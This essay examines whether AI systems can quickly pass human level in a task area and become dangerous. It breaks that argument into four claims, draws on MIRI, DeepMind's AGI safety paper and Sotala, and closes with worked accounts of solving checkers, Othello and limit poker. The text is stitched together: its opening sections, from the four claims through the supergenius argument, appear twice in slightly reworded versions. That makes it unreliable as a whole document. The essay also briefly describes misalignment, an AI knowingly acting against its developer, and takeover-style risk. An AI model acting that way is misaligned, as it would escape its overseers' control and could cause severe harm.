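# Can AI systems quickly reach the limit of a task area and become dangerous?

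## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A recurring argument in artificial intelligence (AI) safety holds that once a machine becomes as good as a person at a task, it will soon perform about as well as the task allows, and that in some kinds of work a machine that good would be dangerous. The usual illustration is the board game Go, where programs went from weak to unbeatable in a very short time. Proponents infer that society may get little warning. Critics answer that board games suit computers in ways that most of the world does not, or that a program can be unbeatable and harmless.

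Those two replies attack different parts of the argument, which is really four claims:

1. Human level is not the limit. AI systems that match the best person at a task can go on to do better.
2. A system can go from human level to near the limit quickly.
3. In areas that matter, the limit lies far above people.
4. A system near the limit can do great harm before others can respond.

A task area, or domain, is a bounded kind of activity in which one can compare performances, such as chess, forecasting or breaking into computer networks. Its limit is the best possible performance. The human range is the span from a beginner to the best person, and headroom is the distance from the best person to the limit. Claim 1 is about whether machines stall, while Claim 3 is about how much headroom the tasks have.

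### How the claims come apart

Each of the four claims can be true when the other three are false. For example, only claim 1 would be true of a program that transcribes clear speech if it took several decades to become slightly better than the best stenographer and put nobody in danger.

Claim 2 is trivially true of noughts and crosses. Any careful adult plays the game perfectly, so there is no headroom above human level. A program that reaches human level has therefore also reached the limit.

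Claim 3 could be the only claim that holds for battery design. Physics probably allows much better batteries than any engineer has built, but a system that learned only by copying engineers might not get past their level. Even a perfect battery designer would have to wait for factories, which gives everyone else plenty of time.

For claim 4, suppose that programs for writing computer worms stop improving once they match a good programmer. The best people are still better, and the limit is only a little above them. A worm written by such a program might still cripple a million machines overnight, and a system nearer the limit could do at least as much damage.

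Superhuman chess play does not establish that AI is dangerous, and AI might still be dangerous even if machines were proven never to greatly exceed people. The full argument, that a system quickly reaches the limit of a task area and does harm with what it finds there, requires all four claims to hold in the same area.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known illustration of the argument comes from a conversation between the podcaster Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. Yudkowsky was discussing AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. He thought "AlphaZero going from 0 to 120 mph in four hours or a day" was a real possibility for general AI too. He added that even a year would be very short, and that his scenario would not happen if the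 improvement took twenty years. In claim 2, a rapid capability gain therefore means a large rise in ability that happens too quickly for people to react, which for Yudkowsky means anything from hours to about a year.

AlphaZero surpassed the knowledge Go masters had built up over centuries in under a day, without training on any human games. Yudkowsky also sees this as evidence against the comforting thought that one artificial mind could never outdo a whole civilisation. Others interpret the result differently because decades of research preceded it.

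MIRI's own statement, *The Problem* (2025), opens its case with the sentence "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." It cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing it. Its other arguments compare computers with brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can redesign a digital system in a way that nobody can redesign a brain. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human head, because a wider birth canal would eventually hinder walking, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

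These are decent reasons to doubt that machines will stall at human level, but they give less support to claim 3. MIRI correctly notes that people are far from optimal at core scientific skills such as mental arithmetic, but pocket calculators closed most of that gap long ago without causing a catastrophe. We have to examine each task separately to learn how far performance can improve beyond human level and whether the improvement would help an attacker.

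Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, also makes this assumption in its planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) gave three reasons for their "no human ceiling" assumption, which is that progress will not stop when AI matches the most capable human at a given task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

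Their first is that machines have already passed people in several tasks. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, on the Elo scale that chess uses to rank players, and the highest human rating ever was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 761 points gives 0.988, which is the 98.8% that Shah and colleagues report as the program's expected win rate. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings against engines and people against people. It also measures the distance from Carlsen up to the program and is silent on how far the program still is from perfect chess. The paper's other examples are the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, shogi and protein structure.

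Another reason is the trend towards general systems, which leads the DeepMind team to expect superhuman skill in more and more tasks. Their examples stop at models from 2024. By June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) took it as given that current models are superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. The last reason is that the DeepMind team looked for a principled argument that progress should stop at the human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", which seems right, although they support it with the observations that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike ours and that more computing power has so far kept increasing ability.

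Together, these points make claim 1 the least likely of the four to be wrong, at least for tasks with a clear definition of success. According to a footnote in the same paper, which is relevant to claim 4, merely automating what people can already do and running it at far greater scale and speed could lead to results beyond anything people accomplish. As with the worm, this requires no headroom.

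### Four kinds of limit

"The best performance possible" is ambiguous, and a system can sit at one kind of limit while it is far from another.

- A perfect test score means that every answer on a fixed test is right, as when a pupil spells all twenty words correctly.
- An optimal solution is a way of acting that nothing could improve on, such as perfect play in noughts and crosses, which always secures at least a draw.
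- Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however able, given the information available: nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.
- The best reachable with given computing power and data is a practical limit, such as the strongest chess that a laptop can play at one minute a move.

A perfect score is the easiest limit to see but the least informative, because the test may have been too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer measures progress. A saturated test doesn't show how much better systems could still get at the subject itself.

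Irreducible error has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that, given everything anyone can measure tonight, the chance of rain tomorrow is p, and a forecaster announces q. Score the forecast by the squared gap between q and what happens, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The average error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce the last term to zero by making q equal to p, but it cannot reduce p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, even the best possible forecaster has an average error of 0.21. A new satellite might lower that minimum, because better measurements move the chance of rain on a given night closer to 0 or 1, but more intelligence applied to the same measurements would not.

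Some writers think that limits of this sort undercut the whole worry. Kaj Sotala discusses their case in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first in a draft (Sotala 2016) and then in a version revised for a physics journal. The draft quotes Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates as one looks further ahead, until extra computing power stops helping. For many kinds of prediction, each step further into the future takes exponentially more measurements. A mind far better than ours might then have only a small advantage over us, because both would face the same uncertainty.

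Sotala accepts in the revised manuscript that uncertain data, uncertain models and finite computing time limit any long-range prediction. But the existence of a limit does not mean that people are near it, or that a machine would need long to get from below human level to well above it. Human brains are constrained by factors unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as energy use and the speed of signals in neurons, so it would be an odd coincidence if more intelligence stopped helping exactly at the human level. This argument does not show how much room there is above human performance in any area, so that has to be measured area by area.

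The paper explains where skill can grow, drawing on the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become good at their jobs, but stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst gets a different puzzle each time and may never find out. AI tasks differ in a similar way, in whether they provide checkable feedback, which is an easily obtained and reliable signal of whether an attempt succeeded, such as a won game or a verified proof.

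Feedback helps only if an area has patterns to learn. Sotala borrows the term "high-validity" from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein for an area with stable links between observable cues and what happens next. Poker has high validity even though luck decides many hands, because good play raises the odds of winning. Predicting the price of a single stock years ahead has almost no validity. Validity also depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory, so an area that seems unpredictable to people might be predictable to a machine that can find subtler patterns.

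A program can practice chess by self-play, which is training on games against copies of itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Computers can't simulate people perfectly, so a program that rehearses conversations against its own model of people learns only what the model already contains, and it needs outside data to discover where the model is wrong. Bill Hibbard, whom Sotala cites for the opposing view, concludes that learning about the world must take time because interaction takes time. Sotala answers that records can replace some of the interaction: chess players spend more time guessing the moves in published games than playing live opponents, and the internet holds a vast record of people dealing with each other. That seems fair for conversation, but it is harder to see what record could replace an experiment that hasn't been run.

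The abstract of the paper's 2016 draft calls it plausible that AI systems could become dominant actors within "mere days or weeks". The revised abstract drops that sentence and concludes only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. Calling the earlier outcome plausible means only that it has not been ruled out, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

### Training time and calendar time

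Much of the disagreement over claim 2 arises because some people measure training time and others measure calendar time. Training time is how long one system takes to learn a task. Calendar time is how long the research field took to build a system that could learn it.

AI took either days or decades to master Go, depending on whether we count one system's training or the whole history of Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days of training. By MIRI's account, Go programs took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Before that year, programs had played badly for decades.

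Claim 2 is about the time after a system reaches human level, so neither of those figures quite fits. The three days include the program's progress from nothing to strong human play, so the stretch beyond that was shorter still. The decades of weak programs came before human level. The year is the closest match in calendar time, though nobody knows how near the Go programs came to perfect play.

Whether to measure speed in calendar time or training time depends on who needs the warning. Calendar time matters to a legislature, which has time to hold hearings if AI systems take twenty years to go from competent to superb in an area. Training time matters to a laboratory that already knows how to train a system, because one that was useless at the last safety check may be superhuman at the next. Training time leaves out failed attempts and design work, and it shrinks when a company adds more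 computers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes making learning speed itself a target and judging systems by how fast they pick up new tasks, on the grounds that this speed is measurable.

The word "gradual" causes the same confusion. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they assume no limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time, since AI might speed up the research itself. Progress can therefore be smooth per unit of computing power and still look abrupt from one month to the next.

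Usefulness can also jump while skill improves gradually. The essay *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses the example of programming assistants. Their underlying skill rose steadily after GitHub's Copilot came out in June 2021, yet according to the essay, only nine months separated a somewhat useful model (Claude 3.7, February 2025) from one that changed how people write software (Opus 4.5, November 2025). The explanation is that errors cascade until a model reaches a certain level of reliability, after which it can get the work done. The pattern is believable, but the endpoints reflect one writer's impression of when the tools became good. A more rigorous measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

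### One area or everything at once

Claim 2 is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off. Recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

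The four claims do not depend on self-improvement. AlphaZero, for example, did no AI research. Its designers fixed the learning method, and the program got better at chess by playing chess. Yudkowsky's list of key claims includes rapid capability gain but not self-improvement. Shah and colleagues likewise treat it as one assumption that AI capability is not capped at the human level and as another that AI may accelerate research, and they give separate evidence for each. Self-improvement would make claim 2 more likely in many areas at once, so AI research deserves attention as a task area. But evidence that self-improvement stalls would not rule out fast progress in a single area.

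AI could also make fast gains without the loop. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that at the top of the human range, small differences in ability produce large differences in achievement. Its example is Einstein, who was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and achieved much more, though his brain had not needed three times the training. If the argument is right, a modest improvement to an AI near that level might have outsized effects. I'd put little weight on it as it stands, because one physicist is thin evidence and scientific achievement also depends on which problems are ready to be solved.

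## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm and how to prevent it. A recurring argument in the field is that once a machine becomes as good as a person at some task, it soon performs about as well as the task allows, and that in some kinds of work a machine that good would be dangerous. The usual example is the board game Go, where programs went from weak to unbeatable in a very short time. People who accept the argument infer that society may get little warning. Critics answer that board games suit computers in ways that most of the world does not, or that a program can be unbeatable and harmless.

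Those two replies attack different parts of the argument, which is really four claims:

1. Human level is not the limit. AI systems that match the best person at a task can go on to do better.
2. A system can go from human level to near the limit quickly.
3. In areas that matter, the limit lies far above people.
4. A system near the limit can do great harm before others can respond.

A task area, or domain, is a bounded kind of activity in which one can compare performances, such as chess, forecasting or breaking into computer networks. Its limit is the best possible performance. The human range runs from a beginner's performance to the best person's, and headroom is the distance from the best person's performance to the limit. Claim 1 is about whether machines stall, while claim 3 is about how much headroom tasks have.

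### How the claims come apart

Each of the four claims can be true when the other three are false. For example, only claim 1 would be true of a program that transcribes clear speech and, over several decades, becomes slightly better than the best stenographer without endangering anyone.

Claim 2 is trivially true of noughts and crosses. Any careful adult plays the game perfectly, so there is no headroom above human level, and a program that reaches human level has also reached the limit.

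Battery design could be a case of claim 3 alone. Physics probably allows much better batteries than any engineer has built, but a system that learned only by copying engineers might never surpass them. Even a perfect battery designer would have to wait for factories to make its batteries, which would give everyone else plenty of time.

For claim 4, suppose that the limit for writing computer worms is only a little above the best people, and that programs stall below both, at the level of a good programmer. A worm of that quality might still cripple a million machines overnight, and a system nearer the limit could do at least as much damage.

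So superhuman chess play does not show that AI is dangerous, and AI could be dangerous even if machines never much exceed people. The full argument, that a system quickly reaches the limit and uses what it finds there to do harm, requires all four claims to hold in the same task area.

### Who makes the argument

In claim 2, a rapid capability gain is a large rise in ability within a time too short for people to react to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, discussed the timescale in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris. AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and he thought it a real possibility that general AI could also go "from 0 to 120 mph in four hours or a day". He said that even a year would be a very short time,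 but that his scenario would not happen if the rise took twenty years. For him, anything from hours to about a year counts as rapid.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero as evidence against the comforting thought that one artificial mind could never outdo a whole civilisation. The program took less than a day to surpass all the knowledge Go masters had built up over centuries, and it did so without seeing a single human game. Others read the result differently, given the decades of research that came before it.

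MIRI makes this claim in *The Problem* (2025), under its first heading, "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." Some of the paper's support is historical. In board games and protein structure prediction, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing it. The rest compares computers with brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can redesign a digital system in a way that nobody can redesign a brain. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human head, because widening the birth canal too far would hinder walking, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

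These are decent reasons to doubt that machines will stall at human level. They support claim 3 less strongly. MIRI correctly points out that people are far from optimal at core scientific skills such as mental arithmetic, but pocket calculators achieved most of the possible improvement long ago and no catastrophe followed. One has to examine each task separately to find out how much improvement over human performance is possible and whether it would help an attacker.

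Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, also makes this assumption in its planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes there is "no human ceiling", meaning that progress will not stop when AI matches the most capable human at a given task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The paper gives three reasons for this assumption.

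One is that machines have already passed people in several tasks. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, on the Elo scale that chess uses to rank players, and the highest human rating ever was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 761 points gives 0.988, which is the 98.8% that Shah and colleagues report as the program's expected win rate. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings against engines and people against people. It also measures only the distance from Carlsen up to the program, and leaves open how far the program still is from perfect chess. The paper's other examples are the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, shogi and protein structure.

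Another reason is the trend towards general systems, which leads the DeepMind team to expect superhuman skill in more and more tasks. Their latest examples are models from 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that current models are superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. Finally, the DeepMind team looked for a principled argument that progress should stop at the human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", which seems right, although they support it by observing that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike ours and that more computing power has so far kept increasing ability.

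Together, these points make claim 1 the safest of the four, at least for tasks with a clear definition of success. According to a footnote in the same paper, which bears on claim 4, merely automating what people can already do and running it at far greater scale and speed could lead to results beyond anything people accomplish. The worm discussed earlier is an example of this, and it requires no headroom.

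### Four kinds of limit

"The best performance possible" is ambiguous, and a system can sit at one kind of limit while it is far from another.

- A perfect test score means that every answer on a fixed test is right, as when a pupil spells all twenty words correctly.
- An optimal solution is a way of acting that nothing could improve on, such as perfect play in noughts and crosses, which always secures at least a draw.
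- Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however able, given the information available: nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.
- The best reachable with given computing power and data is a practical limit, such as the strongest chess that a laptop can play at one minute a move.

A perfect score on a test is the easiest limit to see but the least informative, because the test may have been too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer measures progress. A saturated test doesn't show how much systems can still improve in the subject itself.

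Irreducible error has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that, given everything anyone can measure tonight, the chance of rain tomorrow is p, and a forecaster announces q. Score the forecast by the squared gap between q and what happens, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The average error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce the last term to zero by making q equal to p, but it cannot reduce p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, even the best possible forecaster has an average error of 0.21. Applying more intelligence to the same measurements would not lower that minimum, but a new satellite might, because with better measurements the chance of rain on a given night tends to move closer to 0 or 1.

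Some writers think limits of this sort undercut the worry that AI could quickly become dangerous. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on the risks of advanced AI, considered their argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first in a draft (Sotala 2016) and then in a version revised for a physics journal. The draft quotes Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until extra computing power stops helping. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. A mind far better than ours might therefore have only a small advantage over us, because the same uncertainty would limit both.

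In the revised manuscript, Sotala accepts that uncertain data, uncertain models and finite computing time limit any long-range prediction. But a limit doesn't imply that people are near it, or that a machine would take long to get from below our level to well above it. Human brains are constrained by factors unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as energy use and the speed of signals in neurons, so it would be an odd coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level our biology allows. This is a reasonable point about claim 1, but it doesn't quantify the headroom in any particular area.

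The paper offers an account of where skill can grow, drawing on the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become good at their jobs, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different puzzle each time and may never find out. The counterpart in AI is checkable feedback, an easily obtained and reliable signal of whether an attempt succeeded, such as a won game or a verified proof.

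Feedback helps only if the area has patterns to learn. Sotala takes the term "high-validity" from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who use it for areas with stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. Poker is valid even though luck decides many hands, because good play raises the odds of winning. Predicting the future price of a single stock has practically no validity. An area's validity also depends on what the observer can detect and understand. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory, so an area that seems unpredictable to people might be predictable to a machine that can find subtler patterns.

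A program can improve at chess through self-play, which is training on games against copies of itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. No computer can simulate people perfectly, so a program that rehearses conversations against its own model of human beings needs outside data to discover where the model is wrong. Bill Hibbard, whom Sotala cites for the opposing view, concludes that learning about the world must be slow because interaction takes time. Sotala replies that records can replace some of the interaction, noting that chess players spend more time guessing the moves in published games than playing live opponents, and that the internet holds a vast record of people dealing with each other. That seems fair for conversation, but it is harder to see what record could replace an experiment nobody has run.

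In the abstract of the paper's 2016 draft, Sotala calls it plausible that AI systems could become dominant actors within "mere days or weeks". The revised abstract omits that sentence and concludes only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. Calling the first scenario plausible means only that nobody has ruled it out, and doesn't amount to a forecast.

### Training time and calendar time

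Much of the disagreement over claim 2 arises because some people measure training time and others measure calendar time. Training time is how long one system takes to learn a task. Calendar time is how long the research field took to build a system that could learn it.

How quickly AI mastered Go depends on whether one counts a single system's training time or the calendar time over which Go programs improved, and on when the count starts. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, needed three days of training to go from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player. According to MIRI, Go programs took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Before that, programs had played badly for decades.

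Claim 2 is about the time after a system reaches human level, so neither figure fits it exactly. The three days include learning from scratch, so the improvement beyond strong human play took less time than that. The decades of weak programs came before human level. The year is the closest match in calendar time, though nobody knows how close the Go programs came to perfect play.

The best way to measure speed depends on who needs the warning. Calendar time matters to a legislature, which can hold hearings if AI takes twenty years to go from competent to superb in an area. A laboratory that already knows how to train such a system has to consider training time, because a system that was useless at the last safety check may be superhuman at the next. Training time also leaves out failed attempts and design work, and it often shrinks when a company adds more machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization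 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a goal for the field centred on how fast a system learns new tasks, partly because this speed can be measured.

The same confusion affects the word "gradual". Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they don't assume any limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time, since AI might speed up the research itself. Progress can therefore be smooth per unit of computing power and still appear sudden from one month to the next.

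Usefulness can also jump when skill does not. The essay *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of programming assistants. Their skill rose gradually after GitHub's Copilot came out in June 2021, but by the essay's account only nine months separated a somewhat useful model (Claude 3.7, February 2025) from one that revolutionised coding (Opus 4.5, November 2025). The explanation is that errors cascade until the tool passes a threshold of reliability, after which it can finish the job. The pattern is believable, but the endpoints are one writer's impression of when the tools became good. A more disciplined measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

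### One area or everything at once

Claim 2 is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even for cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains quickly fade. Recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

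The four claims do not depend on self-improvement. AlphaZero did no AI research; it got better at chess by playing chess, using a learning method its designers had fixed. Yudkowsky's list of key claims includes rapid capability gain but not self-improvement. Shah and colleagues likewise make two separate assumptions, each with its own evidence: that AI capability does not stop at the human level, and that research may accelerate. Self-improvement would make claim 2 more likely to hold in many areas at once, but showing that the self-improvement loop dies out would not rule out fast progress in a single area.

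*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* describes another route to fast gains without the loop. It argues that near the top of the human range, small differences in ability produce large differences in achievement. Its example is Einstein, who was a bit better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and accomplished much more. A modest improvement to an AI near that level might then have disproportionately large effects. But one physicist is weak evidence, and scientific achievement also depends on which problems can be solved at the time.

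A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, either in one area or in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences that are useless outside their speciality, as the book chapter *AI as IA* (2025) recounts. One of the chapter's examples is Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The takeoff in chess did not bring a general one with it. *From AGI to ASI* requires a general superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. The comparison with groups also matters for claim 4, because whoever has to respond to an attack is usually an organisation and seldom the single best person in the field.

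### What "dangerous" means

Shah and colleagues consider only "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Extinction would qualify, but so could incidents short of it. A capability counts as dangerous here if it could lead to severe harm before others can respond.

The definition applies regardless of whose intention is behind the harm. A person may direct the system to do damage, which Shah and colleagues call misuse, or the system may knowingly act against what its developer intended, which they call misalignment. MIRI worries chiefly about misalignment, and its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. That estimate also depends on arguments about which goals an AI would end up with, while the four claims are only about what a system could do.

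Ability and persistence are not sufficient for danger either. Stockfish, the top chess program, pursues victory relentlessly, replans around every obstacle and plays far better than any person. MIRI itself uses it to show that goal-directedness alone does not make a system superintelligent. Stockfish is harmless because it can only move chess pieces. Claim 4 therefore depends on what a system's actions can affect and how quickly people can stop or repair the damage, for example by patching software, treating victims or arresting those responsible. They may have AI to help them. They may also have little time if the system is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot switch off the copies.

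Researchers test whether AI systems are dangerous on stand-ins, such as a cyber range (a simulated computer network built to test attack or defence), because they can't let the systems attack a real hospital. Success in a simulation is direct evidence of skill but weaker evidence about harm, especially if the simulation has no defenders who respond to the attack.

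## Checkers and poker, where the limit has been computed

For a few games, researchers have calculated the best possible play, so one can measure how far people were from that limit and how long programs took to reach it.

### The value of a game

Checkers (draughts in Britain) involves no luck and no hidden information. In such a game, every position has a value, which is the result if neither player makes a mistake from there on. One can find these values by working backwards from finished games, where the value is the result itself. One move before the end, the player to move picks the move with the best result, which fixes the value of that position. Repeating this step move by move gives the value of the starting position.

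Anyone with patience can work out the value of every position in noughts and crosses, which has 765 possible positions, according to the reporter Kenneth Chang. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20, so researchers settle for less. A game is weakly solved when someone has found the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures at least that result. It is strongly solved when someone has done the same for every legal position.

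### The checkers proof

In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began work on Chinook, a program meant to challenge the world checkers champion. In 2007 he and his colleagues announced that they had weakly solved checkers. "The starting position, assuming no side makes a mistake, is a draw," he says in Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

The proof works from both ends of the game. For the endgame, the team computed whether each position with one piece on the board is a win, loss or draw, then did the same for two pieces, and so on up to ten. The resulting database covers 39 trillion positions. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most games soon reach a position in the database.

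Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions with known values. They could skip most of the game's positions. Suppose Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies. The team proved that one leads to a draw and that none of the other six is better for White, so this opening is a draw. For Black's six other openings, the team only had to show that Black cannot win, which requires finding just one White reply to each that secures at least a draw. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one five-millionth of the positions in the game.

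Even so, the work took 18 years from start to finish. The team spent seven of those years computing the databases for up to eight pieces, then stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they resumed in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month.

In Chang's report, Schaeffer calls the result "a computational proof", not a formal mathematical one. No person can check it line by line, but the team verified its computations, and other researchers independently confirmed some of them. An isolated error is also unlikely to change the result, because a wrong value 40 moves into the game would have to change the value of every position on the way back to the start.

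Takizawa (2023) later reported solving Othello in *Othello is Solved*, a single-author preprint. The game has an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa reduced the problem to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, solved each on a company supercomputer, and concluded that perfect play again ends in a draw. His program never loses from the starting position, but he doesn't guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder. He suggests chess as the next candidate, though it may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines. The number of positions in checkers is only about the square root of the number in chess.

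### Hidden cards and exploitability

Working backwards fails in poker because a player cannot see the opponent's cards. Whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which depends on how often the player calls. A good strategy must also be unpredictable, so it gives a probability for each action. For example, with a particular hand and after particular bets, a player might raise 70% of the time and call otherwise.

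Exploitability measures how far such a strategy is from perfect. It is the amount by which the strategy's average result falls short of the value of the game against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply to it. For example, rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round has a value of zero. If someone plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so the strategy has an exploitability of 10 cents a round. Mixing the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero.

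Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so it counts as an optimal solution. Like Takizawa's Othello program, it is perfect in the sense that no opponent can beat it on average, but it may not win as much as possible against people who make mistakes. Against the player who favours rock, for example, the equal mix only breaks even, while always playing paper earns 10 cents a round but would lose every round to anyone who noticed.

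### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium through regret matching. After each round, it calculates its regret for each alternative move, which is how much better that move would have done against what the opponent played. It adds up each move's regrets over time and chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.

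The first two rounds below come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the third continues that paper's example. Each list of numbers is in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Probabilities | What happens | Regrets | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors loses to rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
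| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper loses to scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

In round 1 the player picks rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. In round 2 the player therefore picks scissors with probability 2/3, paper with probability 1/3, and rock with probability 0. After round 3 the totals for the three moves are equal, so the player goes back to picking each with equal probability.

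That return is a coincidence, and the probabilities will change again in the next round. They swing so much that an opponent who knew the method could exploit each swing. The average strategy over these three rounds is 1/6 rock, 7/18 paper and 4/9 scissors, which still loses about 22 cents a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. But if both players use regret matching for long enough, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

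Poker has far too many complete strategies for a program to track a regret for each one. Counterfactual regret minimisation gets round this by running regret matching separately at every decision point:

1. Start with some strategy for both players, such as choosing every action with equal probability.
2. At each decision point, calculate how well each available action would do on average, supposing that the player had deliberately steered the game there. Weight each outcome by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to it.
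3. Add the regret for each action to that decision point's running totals.
4. Set new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals.
5. Repeat many times and average the strategies.

The method works because a strategy's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the regrets at its decision points, so making the regret small at each point makes the overall regret small.

### Cepheus and the word "essentially"

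*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) applied a faster version of this method to the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Heads-up limit hold'em has two players, fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 if those that differ only by symmetry are counted once. In 1997 two leading researchers wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so".

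The faster version, CFR+, resets any negative running total to zero, so the program tries an action again as soon as it starts gaining points. Under the ordinary method, the program would wait about 50 rounds to retry an action that had a total of −50 and was gaining one point per round. The team ran 1,579 passes through the whole game on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. This took 68.5 days, or about 900 years of work for a single core.

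The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. Its strategy is not quite perfect, but Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably detect the flaw by playing. They imagine an opponent who always makes the best reply to Cepheus and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. The opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, but the typical swing from luck over that many games is about 39,000, so roughly one such opponent in twenty would still end up behind.

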